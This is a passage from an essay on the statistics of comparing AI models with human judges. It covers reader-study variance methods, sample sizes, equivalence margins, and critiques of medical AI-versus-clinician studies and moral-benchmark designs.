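MS, a mean square estimated from only r readers, measures how much the difference between the two tests varies from reader to reader. The covariance estimates use all the patients, so they are more precise, and the degrees of freedom rise as the covariances contribute more of the total. (A negative Cov2 − Cov3 counts as zero.) In the aorta study, the formula gives about 15 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 2.13. Under the original rule, the p-value would have been about 0.10 instead of 0.0517.

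The main alternative is older. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz published it in 1992, in *Receiver operating characteristic rating analysis*. Their method leaves out one case at a time, recalculates each reader's score, and uses the change to work out a *pseudovalue*, which represents that case's contribution:

pseudovalue = c × (score with all c cases) − (c − 1) × (score without this case)

The method then applies an ordinary analysis of variance to the pseudovalues. If the score is the share of dilemmas on which a judge matches the reference, the pseudovalue for each dilemma is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Kappa and AUC have no such simple score for each dilemma, so the analysis needs the pseudovalues to provide one.

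*A comparison of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods* (Hillis and colleagues, 2005) showed that the two methods give identical results if they use the same accuracy measure, covariance estimates and degrees of freedom. *A comparison of denominator degrees of freedom methods* (Hillis, 2007) found that the older method's degrees of freedom could fall close to zero, which made confidence intervals extremely wide. The new formula for degrees of freedom works for both methods.

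### One model against several judges

In the aorta study, each radiologist used both kinds of scan. A comparison between a model and people isn't paired this way, because the model has one score and each judge has their own, so the differences between judges don't cancel out.

Suppose for now that some outside authority supplies the correct answers. Let M be the model's score, H_j the score of judge j, and J the number of judges. The result of interest is

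D = M − (H_1 + … + H_J)/J

Each score has a long-run value, which it would reach with unlimited dilemmas, plus an error that depends on the dilemmas in the sample:

M = m + e_M

H_j = h + b_j + e_j

Here m is the model's long-run score and h is the long-run average for the population of judges. The term b_j is the amount by which judge j is better or worse than that average, and its standard deviation across judges is σ_b. If the judges are a random sample, then

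variance of D = V + σ_b²/J

V is the variance that comes from the dilemmas. Written out in full, it is

V = Var(e_M) + [Var(e_j) + (J − 1) Cov(e_j, e_k)]/J − 2 Cov(e_M, e_j)

where j and k are two different judges. The last term usually helps. If the same dilemmas are hard for the model and for people, an unusually hard sample lowers both scores, and the difference moves less than either.

Researchers can estimate √V without estimating these pieces separately. For each dilemma, they can record 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, then subtract the share of judges who were right. The standard deviation of these differences, divided by the square root of the number of dilemmas, estimates √V. With 400 dilemmas and a standard deviation of 0.40, the estimate is 0.02.

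Suppose the model leads by 0.05, there are five judges, and σ_b is also 0.05. If the judges are fixed, only the dilemmas matter:

0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5

This is clearly significant. If the judges are random, the variance is 0.02² + 0.05²/5 = 0.0004 + 0.0005 = 0.0009, and the standard error is 0.03:

0.05 / 0.03 = 1.67

This is not significant, even by the lenient threshold of 1.96. A formula like Hillis's gives about 13 degrees of freedom and raises the threshold to 2.16. The model did better than these five people, but another five might well have matched it.

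The observed spread of the judges' scores overstates σ_b somewhat, because it includes luck. If judges score around 0.60 on 400 dilemmas, luck alone can give their scores a standard deviation of up to 0.024. An observed spread of 0.056 could then come from a σ_b of 0.05.

The model has no σ_b of its own because the conclusion concerns only this model. Its answers may still vary from run to run, so researchers should run it several times. A different prompt could also shift its score on every dilemma at once, so researchers would need to sample prompts to draw a conclusion about prompts in general.

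### Why more dilemmas cannot replace more judges

Quadrupling the number of dilemmas cuts V to a quarter but leaves σ_b²/J unchanged. The table continues the example, assuming for simplicity that V depends only on the number of dilemmas. The last column gives the ratio needed for significance at the 5% level.

| Judges | Dilemmas | Standard error | Ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 0.030 | 1.67 | 2.16 |
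| 5 | 1,600 | 0.024 | 2.04 | 2.47 |
| 5 | Unlimited | 0.022 | 2.24 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.025 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.023 | 2.18 | 1.97 |

With five judges, a lead of 0.05 doesn't become significant however many dilemmas are added. Adding dilemmas lowers the standard error, but the error that remains is estimated from only five people, so the threshold for significance rises. Five judges with 1,600 dilemmas and 20 judges with 400 both provide 8,000 verdicts, but only the 20 judges give a significant result.

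Real reader studies have the same limit. Hillis and Schartz use the aorta data to calculate how many patients a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. It would need 213 patients with five random readers and 134 with eight. With three, 2,000 patients are not enough, and by their formulas even unlimited patients would give only about a 60% chance. If the five readers were treated as fixed, 126 patients would be enough.

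They recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general. With fewer, they suggest treating the readers as fixed and saying so. Many moral benchmarks have three to five judges per dilemma, which is near or below that minimum. Having the same few people judge thousands more dilemmas would make a benchmark look more precise without making it much more informative about other people.

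### Better, no worse, or about the same

The example was a test of *superiority*, meaning whether the model was better than people. A developer may need to show only that the model isn't much worse. In a *non-inferiority* test, the developer sets a margin in advance, say 0.05, and checks whether the data rule out the model being worse than people by that much or more. In an *equivalence* test, the developer checks whether the data rule out a difference that large or larger in either direction.

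We can test for superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence using a confidence interval for the model's score minus the average human score. The whole interval must lie above 0 for superiority, above −0.05 for non-inferiority, and between −0.05 and 0.05 for equivalence. (Equivalence tests at the 5% level usually use a slightly narrower 90% interval.) With random judges, the example's 95% interval runs from about −0.015 to 0.115. The model is therefore non-inferior, but we can't conclude that it is superior or equivalent.

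A failed superiority test doesn't show equivalence. In *MSK-LLaVA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three physicians look for fractures in X-rays with and without help from an AI system. The physicians correctly cleared 96.1% of the fracture-free examinations without help and 94.2% with it. The drop wasn't significant (p = 0.35), but the interval for the change ran from −6.0 to 2.2 percentage points, so a loss of five points remained possible. Lee and colleagues rightly warn against reading the result as equivalence.

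A study can also show that two groups differ and that they are equivalent within a set margin. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, built a program to stand in for human readers when engineers test MRI software. Readers saw two brain images and said which contained a pair of dots and which a line. In one of four conditions, people were right 89% of the time and the program 95%. The interval for the difference, 3.4 to 9.5 percentage points, excludes zero but stays within the 10-point margin they had set. Equivalence was the right test because a program that detected much more than people do would be a poor guide to what people can see.

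Yu and colleagues call this margin relatively relaxed and justify it by how much readers vary in published studies. It would be useless for many moral benchmarks. When people split 70–30 on a dilemma, two random people agree 58% of the time, while a coin toss agrees with a person 50% of the time. The coin toss is only 0.08 worse, so it would pass as non-inferior to human judgment in a large enough study. For such dilemmas, the margin has to be well below the difference between how often people agree with each other and how often a coin toss agrees with them.

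The margin also affects how many judges and dilemmas a study needs. Hillis and Schartz show that, to a close approximation, the required size depends on the model's true lead plus the margin. If the model is truly 0.02 better and the margin is 0.03, the study has to be as large as one designed to detect a lead of 0.05. If the model and people are equally good, a margin of 0.05 requires the same size.

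A model and a group of judges could both match the reference 60% of the time but go wrong on different dilemmas, so equal average scores don't make them interchangeable. Hillis (2023) points out a similar problem in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*. In the usual simulations, two tests with equal average scores still differ in ways that identical tests would not.

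### Who should judge which dilemmas

In a *fully crossed* study, every judge answers every dilemma. This is the most efficient design for a given number of judges and dilemmas, but 1,600 dilemmas at a minute each would take each judge about 27 hours. A *split-plot* design divides the work. In its simplest form, each judge gets a separate set of dilemmas.

Yu and colleagues planned their comparison this way because their readers had limited time. In a pilot, three readers all judged the same 50 pairs of images and were right 93.3% of the time. An early version of the program was right on 88% of 4,000 other pairs. Because the two sets of images didn't overlap, the variances simply add up:

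standard error of the difference = √(variance of the human average + variance of the program's score)

Yu and colleagues expected a difference of 0.053 and needed it to stay within a margin of 0.1. Because they planned four tests, they used a stricter threshold of 2.5 standard errors, so the standard error had to be below (0.1 − 0.053)/2.5, or about 0.019. They aimed for 0.0155 and chose four readers with 160 pairs each, 640 in total. Each reader went through their own 160 pairs in all four conditions.

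Based on the pilot's published variance components, the variance of the human average would have been about 0.00029 if all four readers had judged the same 160 pairs. Giving each reader a separate set lowered it to 0.00012 for the same amount of reading, because people who look at the same image provide partly overlapping information. The extra images were easy to produce because a computer generated them.

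The plan was less successful at predicting how much readers would differ. The pilot's components imply that σ_b was only about 0.01, but three readers are too few to establish that. In the main study, the 95% intervals for the difference extended 0.02 to 0.05 on either side, whereas the plan implied about 0.03. People did better than the program in the pilot, but the program averaged higher in all four conditions of the main study.

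Dilemmas are also easy to collect, since Reddit supplies thousands, while careful judges' time is expensive. But a moral benchmark can't go quite as far as Yu and colleagues did. If only one judge sees each dilemma, that judge's verdict can't be compared with another's, so there is no human baseline. The model also couldn't be tested on thousands of extra dilemmas that nobody has judged.

Hillis and Schartz describe a compromise, the *mixed split-plot* design, which divides judges and dilemmas into groups and has every judge answer every dilemma in their group. For example, 20 judges in four groups of five could cover 1,600 dilemmas, with each judge answering 400. That takes 8,000 verdicts, as many as the last row of the table above, but covers four times as many dilemmas, with five verdicts on each.

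### Resampling the judges and the dilemmas together

The formulas above assume roughly normal errors and a score that behaves well. A *bootstrap* assumes less. It imitates a new study by drawing at random from the data of the old one. To allow for new judges as well as new dilemmas, researchers arrange the verdicts in a table with a row for each dilemma and a column for each judge, and then:

1. draw as many rows as there are dilemmas, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all
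2. draw as many columns as there are judges, in the same way
3. calculate the model's score minus the average judge's score from the selected rows and columns
4. repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Drawing whole rows and columns matters because a program that drew individual verdicts would treat 2,000 verdicts from five people as if they came from 2,000 people.

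This two-way bootstrap is only approximate with few judges. It treats the five judges as the whole population, which on average shrinks the between-judge variance to four fifths of its proper size, from 0.0005 to 0.0004 in the running example. It also counts the random scatter of individual verdicts about three times, because that scatter enters through the rows, the columns and their combination. The two errors have opposite signs, and neither matters much with 50 judges and 1,000 dilemmas. Hillis and Schartz note that bootstrap methods have bias problems and that researchers rarely use them for reader studies.

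Published imaging studies differ in which sources of variation they account for. Lee and colleagues used a bootstrap for some of their intervals and state that "Readers were not resampled". For their main result, they averaged the three physicians' answers on each of 116 examinations and tested those averages. Accuracy rose from 88.2% to 94.3% with AI help, and the interval for the gain was 1.1 to 10.9 points. The three physicians gained similar amounts (4.3, 7.8 and 6.0 points), so including the variation between them would reduce the ratio of the gain to its standard error only from about 2.4 to 2.3. But three physicians with less than a year of emergency experience are weak evidence of how much others would vary.

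Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, compared their model with six pathologists at diagnosing brain tumours from tissue removed during surgery. One measure was depth, or how far each diagnosis followed the correct path through four levels of increasing detail. For every slide, they subtracted the pathologists' average depth from the model's. They then reversed the signs of these differences at random, 10,000 times, to see how often chance alone would produce a lead as large as the model's. The p-value was below 0.001, but the test accounted for chance variation only among slides, so the result strictly applies only to these six pathologists, who had between 3 and 22 years of experience.

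Other studies treated both readers and cases as random. *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions* (2026), a dental study, used the pseudovalue method, leaving out each of 56 cases in turn. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026) used the Obuchowski-Rockette model for its AUC.

| Study | What the analysis lets vary | Source of the correct answers |
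|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, reader study | Cases | Two radiologists' consensus |
| Liu and colleagues | Cases | Final diagnosis after surgery |
| Yu and colleagues | Readers and cases | The researchers put the dots or line there |
| *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* | Readers and cases | Tissue examined by a pathologist |

### When the judges supply the reference

The last column shows the main difference between radiology and moral advice. A biopsy result doesn't depend on which radiologists take part in the study. In a moral benchmark, the same people usually provide both the human baseline and the reference, so their scores and the reference are statistically dependent.

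Suppose five judges each give the more common answer to a set of 70–30 dilemmas 70% of the time, independently of one another, and a model always gives it. The model's average agreement with the judges is 0.70, and each judge's average agreement with the other four is 0.58. Now replace one of the judges, Bo, with Clara, who gives the common answer 90% of the time. Clara scores 0.66. The other four judges rise from 0.58 to 0.60, although their answers are the same, because they agree with Clara more often than they did with Bo. The model rises from 0.70 to 0.74 for the same reason. If everyone were scored against a fixed reference, such as a biopsy result, replacing Bo with Clara would not change anyone else's score.

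The formula σ_b²/J assumes that the judges' scores are independent, so it goes wrong here. With unlimited dilemmas, the spread of the five scores (one of 0.66 and four of 0.60) would suggest a standard error of 0.012 for the human average. A better method is to leave out each judge in turn, *both as a judge and as part of the reference*, and recalculate everything. If D_(−j) is the model's lead without judge j, then

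variance of D ≈ ((J − 1)/J) × the sum of (D_(−j) − average of the D_(−j))²

The model leads by 0.12 when Clara is left out and by 0.13 when any other single judge is left out, which gives a standard error of 0.008. The same calculation for the human average gives 0.032. The naive figure of 0.012 is therefore too large for the model's lead and much too small for the human baseline. The lead is fairly stable in this example because a more conventional panel raises the model's score along with everyone else's. A model with unconventional views wouldn't get that increase, so its lead would be less stable.

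The two-way bootstrap needs a correction too. When it draws five judges with replacement, any two draws have a one-in-five chance of being the same judge, and two copies of the same judge always agree. In the original 70–30 example, this raises the apparent agreement between judges from 0.58 to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.664. The model's score stays at 0.70, so its lead shrinks from 12 points to less than 4. To prevent this, the program must skip every comparison between two copies of the same judge.

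Adding readers makes the estimate more precise. If the reference is a majority vote rather than a biopsy, adding readers also raises the score that a good predictor can reach. Tests of whether a model could replace a particular judge must also leave that judge's verdicts out of the reference.

Researchers could instead use two panels, one to set the reference and one to take the test. Radiologists do this when they have no biopsy. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Variability and the Effect of Experience in Cine-MRI* (2023), a study of scans for internal scar tissue, the readers whose consensus set the reference took no part in the accuracy analysis. The original formula then applies to the judges who take the test, but only if the reference panel stays fixed. Other radiologists might have reached a different consensus, although a surgeon could in principle check it by operating. A moral dilemma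 has no comparable check, so the reference panel is a third sample, alongside the test panel and the dilemmas. If the conclusion is about agreement with people in general, the bootstrap has to resample all three.

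## What claims that AI outperforms clinicians show about the comparison

Doctors can disagree about a scan as sharply as other people disagree about a quarrel, but a biopsy or the later course of the illness may show which doctor was right. Many studies in which an AI system beats doctors don't use such a check. In some, "better than doctors" means that the AI agreed more closely with a few specialists, and in others it means that clinicians graded the AI's answers higher.

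### Outcomes, specialists' labels and ratings

Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction*, used two kinds of reference for the same images. Three radiologists and four AI models read mammograms from 179 women. The reference for whether a lesion needed a biopsy came from two breast radiologists who had looked at the images. The reference for whether it was malignant came from tissue analysis or long-term follow-up. The table gives accuracy on standard mammograms:

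| Question | Reference | Radiologists | Models | Models shown the lesion's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a biopsy needed? | Two specialists' label | 85–90% | 64–71% | 61–75% |
| Is it malignant? | Tissue analysis or follow-up | 64–83% | 65–72% | 73–79% |

Every radiologist beat every model on the biopsy question, but on malignancy the ranges overlap. Radiologists may share the specialists' conventions about what looks suspicious, which would help them match the specialists' labels but not necessarily find cancer. But the two questions also differ, and accuracy depends on where each reader sets the threshold between benign and malignant. The AUC doesn't depend on that threshold, and by that measure the radiologists (0.81 to 0.88) scored higher than the models without outlines (0.66 to 0.73). The best model reached 0.87 only with outlines drawn by a person, which the radiologists didn't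 have.

The claim that AI outperforms clinicians is strongest when both are scored against an independent outcome. If a model predicts biopsy results better than the average radiologist does from the same images, it is better at detecting cancer in them, and a radiologist who disagrees with it has some reason to look again. If the answers are instead scored against specialists' labels, a higher score shows only that the model agrees with those specialists more than the average test-taker does. It can't show that the model is better than the specialists, because any disagreement with their labels counts as an error, even if the model is right.

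Ratings are more flexible because a rater can recognise a good answer they wouldn't have thought of. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five senior practitioners rated answers on nine points, from the diagnosis to the dosage, without knowing whether a physician or a model had written them. A win on such ratings means the raters preferred the model's answers. They may have preferred the medical content or the thorough-looking style, although the study reduced differences in style by having physicians fill in the same template as the models.

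Even deciding whether a diagnosis matches the reference takes judgment. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a primary-care comparison with eight physicians, one evaluator normally judged each answer and passed uncertain cases to a senior physician. With a single evaluator per answer, nobody can measure how much the scores depend on the evaluator.

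### Beating the average, the best and the group

A model can score above the clinicians' average and still below most of the clinicians. Ardakani and colleagues also asked the three radiologists to sort breasts into four categories of tissue density. The radiologists matched the specialists' labels 37%, 68% and 59% of the time, an average of 55%. The model Sonnet 4.6, with outlines, matched the labels 57% of the time, above the average but below two of the three radiologists.

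Beating the best clinician is harder, partly because the top scorer was probably lucky. Suppose five equally good clinicians each have an 80% chance of being right on any case. If they each judge 100 cases and their errors are independent, the highest of their five scores will average about 85%. Researchers can avoid this problem by identifying the best clinician on one set of cases and comparing the AI with that clinician on another.

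A group can be better than its best member. If three clinicians are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

A model that is right 85% of the time could outperform each clinician in a group but still be less accurate than the group's majority vote. Real clinicians tend to find the same cases hard, so voting helps them less than it would if their errors were independent.

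How researchers should test a group of clinicians depends on the reference standard. If it is a biopsy result, they can score the majority's diagnosis against it. If it is a set of specialists' labels, the group must not include those specialists, or it would be scored partly against its own judgments. If raters grade the answers instead, the group has to agree on a written answer for them to grade alongside the model's.

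### What the early reviews found

Two reviews examined comparisons between AI and clinicians when the AI systems were mostly image-recognition programs. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019) covered 82 studies. Only 25 tested the program on data from outside its development sample, and only 14 of those also tested health-care professionals on the same sample. In these 14, the programs correctly identified 87.0% of the diseased cases and 92.5% of the healthy ones, compared with 86.4% and 90.5% for the professionals.

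The review calls this equivalent performance, but the 95% interval for the professionals' 86.4% runs from 79.9% to 91.0%, so a difference of several points remains possible. The analysis also took the most accurate result from each study, which favours whichever side had more results to choose from. Tessa Cook, a radiologist, pointed out in Chief Healthcare Executive's *AI Is as Effective as Humans at Diagnosing Disease* (2019) that researchers did not even share a definition of agreement.

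*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies of medical imaging. It excluded studies whose clinicians had helped to establish the correct answers, so self-inclusion bias shouldn't be a problem. But the typical comparison group had only five clinicians, four of them experts, and only 14 studies reported calculating in advance how many cases they needed. The review rated 58 of the 81 studies as at high risk of bias, most often because of their analysis. Data were public for four studies and code for six.

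The claims were much less cautious than the methods. Sixty-one abstracts described AI as at least comparable to clinicians, and 23 of those described it as superior. None of the 23 mentioned that the result still needed testing in prospective trials, which recruit patients first and then follow them.

One of the few randomised trials tested a program for diagnosing cataracts in children. The program had been 98% accurate in an earlier, non-randomised test, but in the trial, which included 350 children, it was 87% accurate, against 99% for senior consultants. Researchers could measure this drop because doctors could establish which children really had cataracts.

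Small groups of clinicians are still common. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found four studies with 13 clinicians in total. The clinicians caught 79% of the tears in the aorta and the programs caught 93%, but the clinicians were slightly better at clearing healthy patients, with 92% cleared correctly against 89% for the programs. Which did better overall depends partly on how much worse a missed tear is than a false alarm. The interval for the clinicians' AUC was 0.18 to 1.00, which covers most of the possible range.

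### Two emergency physicians

The best-known recent claim comes from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, which appeared in *Science*. They took 76 cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital and asked two experienced physicians and OpenAI's model o1 for a list of possible diagnoses at three stages of care. Two other physicians scored each list from 0 to 5 for how close it came to the target diagnosis. The table gives the share of cases in which the list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one:

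| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First examination by a physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model outperformed both physicians at every stage, but its lead over Physician 1 fell from nine patients on arrival to two at admission. The two physicians differed by as much as nine percentage points. Two people are far too few to show how much emergency physicians vary, so the result applies only to them.

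The scoring also involved a good deal of judgment. The two raters gave the same score only 54% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. They weren't told who had written each list, and Brodeur and colleagues report that this blinding worked, because one rater couldn't tell in 83.6% of cases and the other in 94.4%. But the first rater correctly identified the source in 15.2% of cases. If that is a share of all cases, including those where the rater couldn't tell, the rater guessed 16.4% of the time and was right in about nine guesses out of ten. So that rater may have recognised about one list in seven.

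In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), Raj Manrai, one of the study's senior researchers, described its "very large physician baseline". The study compares AI with hundreds of clinicians, but they had answered written cases in earlier research, sometimes very few. On six diagnostic cases, o1-preview scored about 20 points higher than physicians with conventional resources, but the 95% interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9 points. Adding physicians would not fix this, because six cases would still be a small sample of medicine.

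On five cases about treatment and other next steps, the model scored 48 points higher than the physicians, a clearly significant difference. The scoring rules came from a panel of 25 experts, so the result shows that the model's plans fitted the panel's criteria much better than the physicians' plans did. It does not show that the patients would have recovered sooner.

The first version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". The *Science* version claims only that the model, o1, outperformed physicians. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, thought even that was too strong for the press release. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he objected that the task was to give a second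 opinion, not to make real-time decisions about patients. Much stronger models have since replaced o1 and would probably win by more, but a comparison with two physicians would still be weak evidence about physicians in general.

The comparison may also depend on where the physicians work. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) compared models with four physicians in China on emergency patients with chest pain. Both had to choose which examinations to order, and the physicians' choices cost the most. The paper attributes this to defensive medicine, the practice of ordering extra tests to guard against complaints. The physicians' higher costs may therefore reflect their working conditions rather than a lack of skill.

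### HealthBench and the physicians who disagree

OpenAI's HealthBench tests chatbots' answers to health questions. Physicians judged whether answers met criteria such as asking for missing context, and a language model can apply the same criteria. The main evidence for trusting the model as a grader is that it agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. Both rates of agreement range from 55% to 75%.

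In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of the physicians' verdicts. Two physicians usually judged each case, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of verdicts were that the answer met the criterion, physicians would often have agreed by chance. Their chance-corrected agreement works out at about 0.38, almost exactly the same as Anna and Bo's.

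Matching this level is not very demanding. A grader could agree with physicians more than they agree with each other, as in the 70–30 population, so one that only matches their agreement with each other is probably well below the highest agreement possible.

Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to find the source of the disagreement. Differences in how strict physicians were explained 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to pattern noise and occasion noise, but that figure also includes real differences between good and bad answers on which the physicians agreed, because their statistical model has no term for the individual case. The rate at which pairs of physicians disagreed implies that all the noise together makes up about 61% of the variance. Hardly any of it comes from some physicians being stricter than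 others, so replacing the strictest ones would change little.

The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain. Physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty, but if they don't know how old the patient is, they may each imagine a different patient. Missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, though, so better-written questions would leave most of the disagreement in place.

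### Four trainees and four radiologists

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), doctors clearly outperformed AI at diagnosing 50 difficult images. Each reader had to name a single diagnosis per image, with half a point for a partly correct one. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%, while GPT-5, the best of five AI models, scored 30%. The models were those of August 2025, so the scores don't describe current ones.

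For the main comparison, Datta and colleagues averaged the four radiologists' scores on each image and did the same for the trainees. They then compared the groups image by image, as if each group were one reader. This makes the human scores look more certain than they are. The published interval for the trainees, 39% to 52%, doesn't properly account for the chance that four other trainees would have done better or worse.

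Suppose the trainees' individual scores were 33%, 41%, 49% and 57%, which average 45%. Their standard deviation is 10.3 points, so the standard error of the mean is 10.3/√4, or about 5.2. With four people, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about 29% to 61%. GPT-5's 30% falls just inside it. If the radiologists varied by the same amount, their interval would start at about 67%, still far above GPT-5. The small groups therefore cast much more doubt on the claim about trainees than on the one about radiologists.

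Averaging also hides individual results. The trainees' mean of 45% could come from scores of 25%, 45%, 50% and 60%, and then GPT-5 would have beaten one of them. An average doesn't measure how well the group could do together, either. The radiologists' 83% is the score of a typical radiologist, and a majority vote among the four might have scored higher.

Two of the published figures can't be right. The trainees' averages for each type of scan and each body system all lie between 52% and 59%, so their overall average can't be 45%. If the true figure is about 56%, GPT-5 was further behind the trainees than the paper reports. The statistic for the overall test of differences between groups is 336, but with 50 images and seven groups it can't exceed 300. The value would fit 100 images, so the analysis may have counted each image twice.

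### Whether the next reader would agree

In *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, Olayinka (2026) asks how often a program's answers would match those of a qualified reader who has not yet seen the images, rather than whether the AI or the doctors are right. This is the closest medical parallel to a moral benchmark, where there is also no independent test to settle who is right.

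The data are 1,144 selected locations on slides from five breast-cancer patients. At each location, the program HoVer-Net had either detected a cell nucleus or not, and these answers stayed fixed. Five readers had examined the same slides, first without help and later with suggestions from a different program. The target is

θ = P(the program's answer = a future reader's answer)

for the selected locations. Olayinka estimates it with a statistical model of how readers respond. For reader r and location i, without suggestions, the log-odds of marking a nucleus are

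α + d_i + u_r + h_rf + q_ri

Here α is the overall tendency to mark nuclei, and d_i is how easy the nucleus at location i is to detect. The term u_r is how readily reader r marks nuclei in general, h_rf is how that reader responds to the part of the slide containing the location, and q_ri is the reader's reaction to that one location. In a moral benchmark, u_r would be a judge's severity and q_ri the judge's particular reaction to one story.

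The method simulates a future reader by drawing new values for the reader terms, based on how much the five real readers varied. Averaging over many draws gives the probability p that a future reader marks a nucleus at a given location. The expected agreement there is p if HoVer-Net detected a nucleus and 1 − p if it didn't. For example, if p is 0.8, the expected agreement is 80% with a detection and 20% without one. θ is the average expected agreement over all locations.

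| Analysis, without suggestions | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Observed with the five readers | 0.547 |
| Model of the readers alone | 0.528 (0.522 to 0.535) |
| Model in which readers and program find the same locations hard | 0.579 (0.567 to 0.591) |
| Second model, leaving out one patient at a time | 0.499 to 0.646 |
| First model, with extra links between program and readers | 0.420 to 0.629 |

Both main models are reasonable, and the data can't show which is correct. Their intervals don't overlap, so each interval understates how uncertain the answer is. The intervals also describe average agreement across all future readers, and the next reader could agree noticeably more or less than that.

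Observed agreement with HoVer-Net was 0.547 both with and without the suggestions, so they seemed to make no difference on average. But readers switched between agreeing and disagreeing in about 20% of the cases they answered both ways. The 515 switches towards agreement and 503 away from it almost cancelled out. In 800 simulated datasets, the estimated difference between the conditions was usually more reliable than the estimated level of agreement. But when Olayinka made the link between program and readers differ between the two conditions, none of the 95% intervals contained the true difference.

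Agreement of 0.547 is also poor after correction for chance, which reduces it to about 0.06. Without suggestions, readers marked a nucleus at 87% of the locations where HoVer-Net had detected one and at 81% of those where it hadn't. A program that marked a nucleus at every location would have matched the readers about 84% of the time, but it would be useless for finding nuclei.

Olayinka doesn't conclude from this that HoVer-Net was wrong. The dataset includes a consensus label inferred from the readers' answers, but Olayinka doesn't treat it as the truth, since a reader and a program can agree and both be mistaken. Olayinka also doesn't claim that the two conditions are equivalent, because nobody had set an equivalence margin in advance. The study's conclusions extend to readers who resemble these five, but not to new patients.

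### What carries over to moral dilemmas

With almost no change to Olayinka's target, a moral benchmark could report the probability that the next person from a stated population would give the same verdict as the model, and how much that probability changes under other reasonable assumptions. Researchers would need to keep each judge's verdicts separate rather than average them by group as RadLE does. They should also recruit more than two people to represent a profession or a country, and have several raters grade any free-form advice. HealthBench suggests that filling in missing facts will reduce disagreement somewhat, and this should help with moral dilemmas too.

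The case for majority voting doesn't carry over so easily from diagnosis to moral advice. Three clinicians who vote can be right more often than any of them alone because there is a fact about the patient to be right about. If three people vote on whether someone was wrong to hide money from a partner, the result is a better estimate of what most people think, which may not be the right answer. In medicine, a minority can also turn out to be right. If four radiologists see nothing and a fifth sees a tumour, a biopsy may prove the fifth one right, and a model that sided with the fifth would get credit. A model that sided with the minority in a moral benchmark scored by majority vote would lose a point.

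Researchers can still follow up to check the predictions on which advice depends. They could find out whether Finn went on taking walks with his former girlfriend and whether the couple stayed together, but not whether he was wrong to keep quiet about the walks.

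## Tests of whether a model can take the place of one human judge

Researchers have no way to check moral verdicts, but they can test whether a panel's verdicts on Finn would still agree about as well if a model replaced one of the human judges. Three recent tests give a yes-or-no answer. Researchers designed them to find out when a language model can replace people who are paid to label data, so the tests mostly concern verdicts and ratings, not advice.

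### Holding out each judge in turn

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each judge separately. They recommend at least three judges and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. For a set of dilemmas, the test works like this:

1. Set one judge aside, say Anna.
2. For each dilemma, work out what share of the other judges agree with the model, and what share agree with Anna.
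3. Count how often the model does at least as well as Anna, and how often Anna does at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
4. Test whether the model's proportion is higher than Anna's minus a margin ε.
5. Do the same for every other judge, and correct for the number of tests.
6. Pass the model if it wins against at least half of the judges.

If d is Anna's proportion minus the model's, s is the standard deviation of that difference across dilemmas, and n is the number of dilemmas, the test statistic is

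t = (d − ε) / (s/√n)

The model beats Anna if t is far enough below zero. Suppose Anna and two other judges each independently have a 70% chance of answering A and a 30% chance of answering B on every dilemma, and the model always gives the more common answer, A. When Anna also answers A, she and the model tie. When she answers B, the other two judges both agree with the model 49% of the time, both agree with her 9% of the time, and otherwise split, which is also a tie. The model therefore does at least as well as Anna on 97.3% of dilemmas, and she does at least as well as the model on 85.3%. With 100 dilemmas and no margin, t is about −3, so the model clearly beats Anna.

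The correction is necessary because a model compared with many judges will beat some of them by luck. The comparisons also overlap, since Anna and Bo help to score each other. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which allows for this overlap and keeps the expected share of wins that are false at 5% or less. With three judges, the model beats all of them if every p-value is below about 0.027. Otherwise, it beats two if the two smallest p-values are below about 0.018.

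The ideal model under this test is provably one that always predicts the judges' majority vote. No judge can do better on any dilemma, so siding with the minority never improves a model's score.

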